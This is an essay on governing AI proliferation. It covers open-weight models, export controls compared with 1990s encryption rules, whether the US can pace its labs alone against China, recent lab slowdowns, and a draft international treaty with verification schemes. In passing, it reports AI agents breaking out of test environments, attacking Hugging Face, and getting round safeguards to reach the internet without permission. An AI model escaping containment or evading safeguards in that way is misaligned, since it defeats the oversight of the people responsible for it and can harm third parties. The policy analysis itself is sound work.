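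In his Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) agrees about the problem but not the solution. He argues that most AI rules assume a dangerous model needs an enormous data centre that inspectors can find. He expects this to become less true as models get smaller, developers train them across scattered computers, and scaffolding adds abilities after training.

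One estimate Kembery cites has the efficiency of language models doubling every 8.4 months, which would cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about 140-fold in five years. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months, which would mean a cut of anywhere from about 2,500-fold to 25-fold. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from diminishing returns to compute. Kembery still sees a role for control, and would extend it to algorithms, data and smaller pools of computing, and tighten information security.

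Most countries can't train a frontier model, but open weights give them AI they can run and adapt themselves. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers what would happen if rich countries cut off that supply without offering another. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, he argues that users would turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and suppliers outside Western rules, where auditors see less. He still wants controls, but he would put them in the hardware. Chips would keep a verifiable record of training runs, and an international body would oversee the system, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

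### What the companies argue, and what they sell

The companies made their case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that followed the release of Kimi K3. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August.

The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their main argument is that open weights increase competition. A startup or a hospital can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every small task. Customers can keep their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories expect competition to spread to cloud computing, chips and applications as well as models, and to lower prices in all of them. They also share Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about relying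 on a few closed models, which they call "single points of failure".

They ask the US government to provide more computing power for startups and researchers, along with shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want the law to distinguish between ordinary distillation and unlawful extraction from closed models, which is close to what Amodei asks for.

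Most of the signatories would gain from this policy. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run downloaded models. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers for the same purpose, so a free model brings them business whoever made it. Meta and Mistral publish weights, and Hugging Face distributes them. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that need cheap models. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, a coding platform that also signed, told Fortune that a ban would set an awful precedent (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

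The motives of Google and OpenAI are harder to judge, because cheap open models compete with the closed ones they sell. The academic case also has a slight connection to the letter, since Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla, which signed it. But *AI as Normal Technology* came out fifteen months before the letter, and its argument has little to do with anyone's sales.

### Copies, substitutes and the law-abiding

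Narayanan and Kapoor developed their case further in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute piece replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor see no similar physical bottleneck in AI.

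Anthropic would answer that chips are the bottleneck, but the two sides mostly have different aims for chip controls. A chip shortage limits who can train the next frontier model but does little to limit who runs the last one. Kapoor and Narayanan accept chip controls as a modest way for a country to protect its lead. Their only objection is that the controls don't keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because open-weight models follow the frontier within months. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) goes further and recommends abandoning export controls that miss their aims.

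When one government restricts a product, customers can also look elsewhere. In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department banned Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, then reversed the ban. Lawfare reports that the Japanese lab Sakana advertised its model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open weights. These announcements show that sellers expected customers to switch, but they don't show how many did.

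Gomes offers further, indirect evidence of displacement. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their employers had prohibited. Both cases show people evading a restriction. To show that the restriction did more harm than good, Gomes would also need to know how many people obeyed it, which smuggling figures don't measure. He acknowledges that monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more users where auditors can see them.

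The third complaint is that restrictions bind law-abiding people first. *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a post by the security-software vendor Corgea, observes that attackers won't apply for an export licence, while security teams who work in the open will comply. Amodei makes the same point about a ban on American companies using Chinese models.

The argument that criminals ignore the law is weaker against rules for developers. If a lab never publishes a dangerous model, a criminal can't download it. Whether he can get a similar model elsewhere depends on how far behind the other labs are and whether their governments restrain them.

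### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to restrain the spread of software before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so shorter keys are easier to guess. Products with 40-bit keys generally faced looser export rules.

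A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer that tries a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. Trying every 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard, a widely used algorithm of the time, would take the same computer more than two years. The controls thus steered foreign customers towards encryption that an intelligence agency could break.

According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), US export controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials thought would happen anyway. They were also meant to keep the government informed, because a company that wanted a licence had to explain its product.

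Foreign companies filled the gap. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 seventeen months earlier. At least 167 used strong algorithms, and the products were on average as good as American ones. Some foreign sellers told customers that buying American meant red tape and weak encryption. The German firm Brokat got into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and later took half the European market.

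Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The count also leaves out how many people used each product, and a government study three years earlier had found that American software still dominated world markets.

The US government also tried to control the encryption people used within the United States. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption while two government agencies held the keys. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* recounts that Senator Patrick Leahy doubted any sophisticated criminal would choose a code the government could read when so many others were on sale. Then Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving the government access.

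In January 2000 the government dropped most of its export controls on encryption, allowing companies to sell encryption of any strength to almost any private customer abroad after a technical review. *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) later found at least 865 encryption products from 55 countries, with two-thirds of the sellers outside the United States.

The Commerce Department still claimed that the controls had worked. Its Bureau of Export Administration argued in the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) that a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption, and that most new producers were in friendly countries. But the bureau was judging its own programme, and outsiders could hardly check its claims because President Clinton had ruled in 1996 that the facts about foreign competition couldn't be disclosed in public or in court without revealing classified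 information. The precedent is therefore good evidence that controls on software fail to stop its spread, but we can learn little from it about how long they delay that spread or what the delay is worth.

The comparison with encryption suits open weights better than closed models. A competent programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, while a new frontier model takes thousands of chips and months of work. Once the weights are public, though, copying them is as easy as copying an encryption program. The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer, and Corgea concedes that this makes restrictions more enforceable than they ever were for encryption. In 2001, Commerce officials similarly found proprietary encryption easier to control than open-source encryption.

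The spread of AI models could also do more harm than the spread of encryption did. Encryption meant police and spies could read fewer messages, but it gave the public secure online banking and shopping. An AI model might help someone start an epidemic. That risk doesn't make controls on models more likely to work, but it makes even a short delay more valuable.

### What governments would do instead

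Much of the alternative to restriction is ordinary security work. Kapoor and Narayanan want software companies to fix flaws faster and pay outsiders who report them. They also want experts to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which can't afford such tests now. Fixing a flaw protects against attackers who exploit it with an open model, a closed model or no AI at all.

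For biology, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories send the sequence they want to a manufacturer, which can compare it with the sequences of dangerous organisms before filling the order. Governments could also track access to dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the safeguards by trying to get round them. But a buyer turned away by one manufacturer can try another that doesn't screen, so screening also needs many countries to take part.

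Liability would give companies a reason to be careful. Gomes points to the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, under which a company that deploys a modified model can be liable for the harm a defective product causes. Such a rule works on businesses that can be identified and can pay damages, but it does little to deter anonymous attackers. Even when the defendant is a business, the victim may struggle to prove that the model caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the threat of lawsuits can also discourage useful development.

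Rules for cloud hosts would reach some of the people whom developers can't see. Gomes suggests audits, reporting duties, and liability for platforms that host models on hardware without his proposed checks. Truth on the Market also directs policymakers towards the companies that provide access to models. Many users of a model as large as Kimi K3 will rent the machines they run it on, but rules for hosts wouldn't reach people who run small models on their own laptops.

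Incident reporting would show governments which harms actually occur. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the existing AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so its contents depend on what journalists choose to cover. They find it striking how little anyone knows about how attackers use AI. Requiring companies to report incidents would help, although attackers won't report their own activity.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect these measures to burden society far less than strict nonproliferation would, but they don't estimate the burden of either approach or give a timetable. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is that the president can quickly restrict a few AI companies on his own authority, whereas resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They find little concrete federal action so far, even on measures that both camps support.

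### Who gains from the same model, attackers or defenders?

If defenders gain as much as attackers from a new model, its spread may do little net harm. The open letter's signatories hold that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses first. In cybersecurity, the history of fuzzers gives this view some support. These programs feed huge numbers of odd inputs to other software and record what makes it crash. They have long found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that fuzzers still helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders had money for the work and deeper access to the systems they were testing.

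They admit that earlier transitions were rough. When self-spreading malware was new, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The fuzzer comparison is also less reassuring than it looks, because a fuzzer only finds crashes, while a capable AI model may also be able to turn them into attacks. Defenders also have to install each fix everywhere. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may run old equipment that nobody dares to switch off, and better flaw-finding won't get that equipment fixed any sooner.

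Defenders can also have good models without the weights being public. According to Corgea, about a hundred vetted American organisations regained access to Mythos, another Anthropic model, after the government eased its restrictions. The letter's argument about defence therefore supports wide access for defenders, which a closed developer could in principle provide. But a list of a hundred American organisations excludes nearly every school and small hospital, and every defender abroad. Open weights would be available to them, but they would need staff who could use a model for defence.

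Biology is the harder case for the resilience view, because a vaccine developer with the same AI model as an attacker must still test the vaccine on people, manufacture it and distribute it. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines, as an example of how slow this can be. He fears that an attacker could work much faster, with widely available materials, but offers no test results to support this.

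Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about biological weapons is already online and that existing precautions against bioterrorism would also work against AI-assisted attackers. An attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can make each of these steps harder, so a vaccine need not be the first line of defence.

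The disagreement is about how much the physical obstacles still matter once a good model is giving advice. If the model only repeats what a search engine finds, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI changes little. If it can also tell a beginner why his experiment failed, it supplies some of the skill they assume he lacks. If the materials are as easy to get as Amodei fears, screening catches less. Neither side offers measurements, and the signatories' general claim about defenders doesn't mention biology.

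### What a delay is worth

A restriction that eventually fails can still give defenders time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and say that well-run tests before release could shift the advantage towards defenders. Just Security similarly argues that export controls may gain time but no longer decide who leads in AI. Delay was also one of the two purposes of the encryption controls in the 1990s.

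The delay is useful only if someone uses it to prepare. Suppose open-weight models reach each new level of hacking skill six months after the best closed model. If software companies can use the closed model from the start, they have six months to find and fix the flaws that the open one will expose. The next closed model gives them another six months to prepare for whatever it does better. Publishing the best weights immediately would eliminate that head start, a serious drawback that the open letter doesn't address.

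In biology, a vaccine programme takes years, so six months would cover only a small part of it. Six months might be long enough to improve the screening of DNA orders if the law and the money were already in place. Kapoor and Narayanan want that work to start now, but they acknowledge that Washington is slow at this kind of task.

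## The view that a leading country can slow down alone

Slowing down the frontier labs is one way to give defenders more time. The usual reply in Washington is that China would carry on regardless. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

His reply assumes that Chinese labs would advance at much the same speed whatever American labs did. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, disputes this in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026). It compares fast following to drafting in a bicycle race, where a rider close behind the leader needs far less effort to keep up because he meets less wind. If the leader slows down, the second rider can pass only by facing the wind himself. ChinaTalk concludes that the United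 States could restrain its own labs without an agreement with China and probably stay ahead.

### How much Chinese labs gain by following

The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk relies mainly on IFP, a Washington think tank, to estimate how far they would trail with nobody to follow. According to IFP, the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation shortens this lead by 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch measures.

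ChinaTalk suspects that fast following saves Chinese labs slightly more than 6.5 months, because it involves more than distillation. Frontier labs pay high prices for new datasets and for the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error. A lab that waits a few months may get the same material for a fraction of the price. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* describes a similar delay, in which other labs can buy from a supplier only after its exclusive deal ends. Followers also read about promising techniques, and spies may steal others. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that Chinese labs are 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow.

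The second figure is much less certain than the first. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's 13 months imply 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of compute. But *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the whole country's advantage at 9 to 1, and that of one leading American lab over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1. Since a single lab trains each model, the lab-to-lab ratio may be the relevant one. At IFP's rate, it implies a lead of 5.9 months. Compute alone would then explain nearly all of the lag, and following would help very little.

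Scott Alexander's estimate is far higher. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he describes a Chinese plan to use smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep the gap at one or two years instead of four or five. Smuggling and theft together would then narrow the gap by about three years. The R1 experiments can't show which estimate is right, because they measured how much small models gained from a larger one, not how much a flagship model gains from a foreign rival.

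ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs get more out of each chip, citing an argument by Epoch's Anson Ho that labs short of compute have no particular reason to find better methods sooner. Chinese labs have made some famous gains in efficiency, but American labs can copy them.

### Giving up compute

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, American labs face limits on what they may put into development, such as a law that would cap their research compute or restrict their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the lead considerably but not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a lab that gives up half its compute falls back by much less than half.

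The table applies the rate implied by IFP's figures, 3.25 months per doubling. One of the last two columns assumes that fast following always removes half of the lead that compute would give, and the other assumes that it always removes 6.5 months.

| Compute that American labs keep | Advantage over Chinese labs | Lead without fast following (months) | Lead if following wins back half (months) | Lead if following wins back 6.5 months (months) |
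|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

With half its compute, the United States keeps a lead under either assumption. With a quarter, whether it keeps one depends on what followers can still learn as they get closer. Followers gain less from copying as the gap narrows, and mtslive's *America First* observes that labs dependent on American models wouldn't necessarily take over if those models stopped improving. This favours the assumption that followers close a share of the gap. But the rate is a long-run average, and no one has observed a frontier lab giving up three-quarters of its chips.

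Parrack reaches a similar conclusion from research speed. He estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5), because experiments run in parallel only up to a point. The lab could therefore match its counterpart's speed with about 29% of its chips and use the rest for safety work, security and customers. Parrack also thinks a steadier pace may set a lab back less than it seems to. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents broke out of their test environments.

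A limit on automated research would weaken Parrack's argument, though. He expects the American advantage in compute to matter more as AI systems do more of the research, since a lab with more chips can run more artificial researchers. If only Chinese labs could run them, some of that advantage would disappear, although Chinese labs would still be automating research with weaker models and fewer chips.

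### Holding finished models back

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American labs develop at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Chinese labs would then have to learn from older models.

Suppose an American lab finishes a model on 1 January. ChinaTalk guesses that holding models back already adds about two months to the lead that Epoch measures, so assume the lab releases this one on 1 March. If a Chinese lab matches it seven months after release, that happens on 1 October, nine months after the American lab finished it. If the law adds six months of testing, the release moves to 1 September.

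If Chinese labs can advance only by learning from released models, their version is also delayed by six months, to 1 April of the next year, but it still arrives on 1 October if they don't need American models at all.

| Extra delay before release | Effect on Chinese labs | From American completion to Chinese equivalent (months) | From American release to Chinese equivalent (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
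| None | | 9 | 7 |
| Six months | They slip by six months | 15 | 7 |
| Six months | They slip by three months | 12 | 4 |
| Six months | They don't slip | 9 | 1 |

The third column shows the true gap, between the best models each side has, released or not. The American lab's own work never slowed, so this gap doesn't shrink in any row, even though the gap the public can see may nearly vanish. The true gap may even grow, though not much beyond 15 or 16 months, which is how far behind ChinaTalk's figures imply Chinese labs would be if they learned nothing from America.

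This result depends on several conditions. American labs must be able to use the new model internally during the delay, or their own progress will slow too. They must prevent theft of its weights and methods. They need enough money to keep training while a finished product earns nothing, and ChinaTalk accepts that they would lose sales, though not necessarily to Chinese labs. All the leading American labs must also wait, because Chinese labs can learn from a model that any one of them releases.

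ChinaTalk acknowledges that delaying a model's release does not slow the growth of capabilities. This matters because some of the danger comes before release. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so a longer wait before public release would not have prevented the attack.

### How large a lead is enough

That attack was one of two reasons Amodei gave for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. He thought this had sped up progress sharply since about the summer. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that labs in democracies agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace of development, and that governments seek an understanding with China.

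Amodei argues that any slowdown by the democracies alone must be limited, because if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wants to make that lead as large as possible first, through chip controls and action against distillation.

He hopes for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. But he also says that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and even a twelve-month lead would allow only the minimum delay he hopes for.

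But Amodei's limit applies if Chinese projects don't slow down too, and ChinaTalk questions that assumption. If the lead is seven months and American labs drop to half speed, Chinese labs at full speed catch up in 14 months. If having less to copy slows the Chinese labs to three-quarters speed, they need 28 months. If it slows them to half speed, they never catch up. So how long a leader can slow down before others catch up depends at least as much on how far they rely on its work as on the size of its lead.

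Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, objects that nobody says how large the lead would have to be. People in Washington told Qian they would be more comfortable with pacing if the United States were further ahead, but none of them had a clear answer when asked how far ahead would be enough. Qian infers from their policies that the answer is "the larger, the better". Some of those policies would also speed up American AI, even through recursive self-improvement, which pacing is meant to restrain.

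Qian thinks the fear of China has little to do with measured capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but the power is little use without enough advanced chips. Prominent researchers have gone back to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. If officials want a larger lead each time they have a new worry about China, they will never decide it is time to slow down.

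Whether a leading country can slow down alone depends on how large its lead is and how much time safety work needs. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks this work needs many years, far longer than any lead the United States has, and so expects that an international agreement will be necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if the worry is that China would go on to advance the frontier itself. The present lead is long enough if a few months of testing are sufficient, but if Lifland is right, even ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months would be far too short.

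### What the labs have done by themselves

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training and gives a model its general abilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no particular incident caused it. Anthropic wants to use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and that the company is moving more than a hundred people to safety and related work, in addition to the dozens it has already moved.

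Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its controls.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier lab and to let a government agency extend it. The wait would give people time to study a model before labs use it to build the next one.

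In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström argues that the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He optimistically assumes that reaching the most dangerous capabilities would take six more generations of Claude, so the waits would total 84 days. Under the legal version, with waits of 60 to 90 days, the total would be 12 to 18 months, which is at least as long as the lead Amodei describes. The actual slowdown would be smaller because labs could continue research with the previous model while they waited. Even so, the legal version might use up much of the lead if Chinese labs didn't slow down.

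The six-week delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company lost six weeks of work in a year at that pace, it would still be improving them about 1.8 times as fast as it was a year earlier.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they proposed shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had itself delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

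Other releases went ahead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

A company that slows down alone mostly loses ground to its American rivals because, according to Amodei, the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that it probably lost a large part of its several-month lead as a result. ChinaTalk's argument is about a whole country slowing down, which would require a law or a binding agreement among the American labs.

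### What followers could use instead

Chinese labs have already begun to lose some of what they get from American labs. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese labs' lag should grow towards ChinaTalk's figure of 13 or 14 months. A release delay would then deprive them of less, because they would already have learned to work without most of that data.

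The defences may not last, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. ChinaTalk reports that middlemen in China resell access to Claude through foreign computers, and that some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. When a model writes software, the customer has to see the code and the commands the model runs, even if its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese lab can test that code, keep what works and train on it.

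If an American lab delayed releasing a model, Chinese labs couldn't use its outputs while it stayed inside the lab. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA for *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that losing American outputs would mainly slow the updates Chinese labs release between flagships. The flagships need large pretraining runs, which depend more on chips. One person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that if the company lost all its rented computing abroad, its major releases might come more than a year apart instead of about six months apart.

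Huawei chips could make up part of that loss. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, an American slowdown would give Chinese labs time to become less dependent.

Keeping the lead wouldn't stop capabilities from spreading either. In ChinaTalk's best case, six more months of testing would delay a Chinese equivalent from nine months after the American model's completion to 15, but it would probably still have open weights that anyone could download. In the worst case, the extra testing wouldn't delay the Chinese model at all, and it would appear only a month after the American release. Defenders who had waited for that release would then have one month to prepare instead of seven, unless the American lab had given them the model early.

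### A lead that outsiders cannot see

Release delays would also make the lead harder to measure. Epoch dates models by public release, so in the worst case its figures would show the American lead falling from seven months to one, although nothing had changed inside the labs. Officials who already worry about China catching up would probably want to end the delays.

Labs could tell the government what they were holding back, but they have an interest in what it believes. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either the original November date or the day pretraining starts. The best evidence that the delay is real is that Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, but this doesn't show how much capability Anthropic gave up.

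The embedded evaluators could check more, and Anthropic has let in several organisations, including METR. Mowshowitz writes that labs have so far not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Chinese officials would know still less, and could hardly tell whether an American lab was spending six months testing a finished model or secretly using it to build the next one.

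## The view that only an agreement between states will work

American and Chinese officials can't see whether labs in the other country have really slowed down. Some researchers conclude that neither country will hold back for long unless the other promises to do the same and lets inspectors check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, has warned about superintelligent AI for about two decades. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published one of the most detailed plans, a draft treaty.

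### Why the least cautious lab decides

Suppose nine labs decide that a certain kind of model is too dangerous to publish, and a tenth publishes one anyway. Anyone can now download it, fine-tune it, merge it with other models or train other models on its outputs. The other nine labs have delayed access to the capability, but they haven't prevented anyone from getting it.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Licences are a poor substitute for common rules. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. A government can restrain its own labs, but its citizens are still exposed to models released by labs in other countries.

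The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even when nobody is reckless. In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally created a strain of HIV that spreads through the air, and each must decide whether to publish the finding. Each honestly estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and each estimate is somewhat wrong. The scientist who most overestimates the benefits is the one who publishes. The more scientists there are, the larger the biggest overestimate is likely to be.

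The same holds for labs. If each of ten labs has a 10% chance of releasing a given dangerous capability within a year, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. The 10% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure. The table shows the results for different numbers of labs and levels of caution.

| Labs able to release the capability | Chance that each does so in a year | Chance that at least one does |
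|---|---|---|
| Ten | 10% | 65% |
| Twenty | 10% | 88% |
| Four, after one government stops the other six | 10% | 34% |
| Nine careful labs and one careless lab | 1% for the careful, 50% for the careless | 54% |
| Only the careless lab, after a government stops the nine | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows are the best argument for an agreement. A government that completely stops nine careful labs reduces the risk by only four percentage points if the careless lab is abroad.

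These sums assume that each lab decides independently. Real labs read the same papers, run similar safety tests and watch their rivals. Suppose they all rely on one test, which misses the danger one year in five. In the years when it does, each lab has a 50% chance of releasing the capability, and in other years none does. Each lab's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one releases it is only about 20%. Shared information can therefore greatly reduce the risk, although one bad test would then mislead every lab at once.

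Competition makes a release more likely. If ten labs decide independently, and fear of being beaten raises each one's chance of releasing a model from 10% to 20%, the chance of at least one release rises from 65% to 89%. Reuse also increases the number of labs, because a group that could not have trained a strong model can modify one that somebody else published.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people who could each act alone defer to the group. If at least six of ten labs had to approve a release, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful one, about one in 6,800 harmful releases would get through. If any single lab could veto a release, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, 65% of harmless releases would be blocked. No existing body can hold labs in Hangzhou and San Francisco to either rule, but their governments could if they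 agreed on one.

### What an agreement would contain

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), begins with a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal if the developer declared them and accepted monitoring. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using today's models.

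The ban is strict. DeepSeek V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, was published in December 2024. It uses 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active weight per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the limit.

The draft also regulates chips. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility, where monitors could check what it was doing. The parties would track new chips from the factory onwards, and inspectors could demand to visit suspicious sites.

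The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and training software might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 16 chips need 18 days to do 10²² operations and five years to do 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of legal size could therefore complete a small run within weeks but would need years to complete a banned one.

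Finally, the draft prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Better training methods weaken any limit counted in operations, because they produce more capability per operation. The ban on research is also the most intrusive part of the plan. It would make some work done on a whiteboard illegal, and governments would depend on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to detect it.

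*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the think tank IFP, suggests a milder agreement. Governments would first define when automated AI research becomes too risky. Labs that crossed that line would then move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they want the United States to prepare for it.

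A milder agreement would be harder to check. An inspector enforcing MIRI's ban mainly has to know how large a training run is, while one enforcing the IFP proposal has to distinguish safety research from capability research on the same chips. Fist and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that without better verification, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing.

### What inspectors could check

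Finding large data centres is the easiest part of checking compliance. Intelligence agencies can look for them with satellite images and heat sensors, and can compare the number of chips factories have made with the number owners have declared. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Fist and colleagues list several ideas, including chips that report on the code they run, power meters that help identify the type of work, and AI systems trusted by both sides that would inspect secret data without revealing it.

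Another idea is the spot check, which Yonadav Shavit worked out for AI training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the data used between them. An inspector picks a stretch at random, repeats it on trusted hardware and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. If 1% of the stretches are false, an inspector who repeats 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors could therefore verify a run that lasted months by repeating only a small part of it.

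None of this technology is mature. Fist and colleagues write that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world are working on it. They propose a contest in which teams get small computer clusters, sign mock agreements with each other, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. They also want a pilot data centre that outsiders can fully verify, with intelligence agencies then trying to defeat the verification.

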